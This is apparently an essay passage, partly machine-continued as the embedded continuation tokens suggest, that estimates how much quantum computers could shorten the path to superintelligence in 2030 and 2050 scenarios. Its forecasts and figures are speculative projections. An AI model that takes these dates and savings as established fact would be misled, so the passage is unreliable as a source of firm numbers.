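At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Michael Nielsen suggested that conventional AIs might come first and then build quantum ones. More speculatively, according to The New Atlantis, he suggested that a quantum AI might understand quantum mechanics better than we do, because people evolved in a world where quantum effects are hard to see. The reporter noted that he didn't explain how. A program doesn't automatically understand the physics of its own chip, and today's AI systems learn quantum mechanics from textbooks, as people do.

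Nielsen's suggestion about the order now looks much more accurate. AI is already improving quantum computers, which have so far contributed almost nothing to AI. If the trend continues, an automated researcher could be working on quantum hardware in 2028, before any maker has a large fault-tolerant machine. Useful quantum computers might then arrive in 2030 instead of 2033.

That could increase R, but only if AI brings quantum computing forward by more years than it brings superintelligence forward. Suppose that without this speedup, the first useful quantum machine would arrive in 2033 and superintelligence in 2035. If AI brings the quantum machine forward by three years and superintelligence by one, R grows from two years to four. If it brings superintelligence forward by five years instead of one, R falls to zero. AI research probably benefits more, because an AI can test a new training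 method by running a program, while quantum engineers often have to wait for physical equipment.

### If superintelligence arrives in 2030

In the early case, R is one year at most. Starling and Apollo would have to arrive on time in 2029, and AI companies would have to find a use for them almost immediately. Starling wouldn't be big enough for the smaller FeMoco model, which needs more than five times as many logical qubits. If quantum computers did 5% of AI's computing work that year, the saving would be 12 days. If the first useful machine arrived in 2033, there would be no saving.

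This wouldn't change much if AI took several years longer. If superintelligence arrived in 2036, R would be three years, but the first useful quantum machines would be few and expensive, and a new chip material would still be in development.

### If superintelligence arrives in 2050

In the late case, quantum computers have about 17 years to contribute. Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year until 2050, since it would then be more than 10¹⁶ times its present level. If growth slows to 30% a year, quantum computers would save ten months by doing 20% of the work, or 2.6 years by doing half. Researchers would also have had years to experiment on large quantum machines.

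Better materials also become more valuable, because a material that a quantum computer identified in 2033 would have time to reach data centres. If it doubled the speed of every chip while computing power was growing by 30% a year, the threshold would arrive 2.6 years sooner. At today's growth rate, the same doubling would bring it forward by five months.

But how much quantum computers could help depends largely on why superintelligence is late. If chips and power have become the main limit, a new source of computing power or a better material could save years. If AI companies have plenty of computing power in 2045 but still don't know how to make a system that learns from experience as well as a person does, faster computers may not help much. Ordinary computers will also have had two more decades to improve, and researchers as long to find classical replacements for quantum algorithms.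 A long wait gives quantum computers time to become useful, but they would still need an algorithm that speeds up a large part of AI's work.
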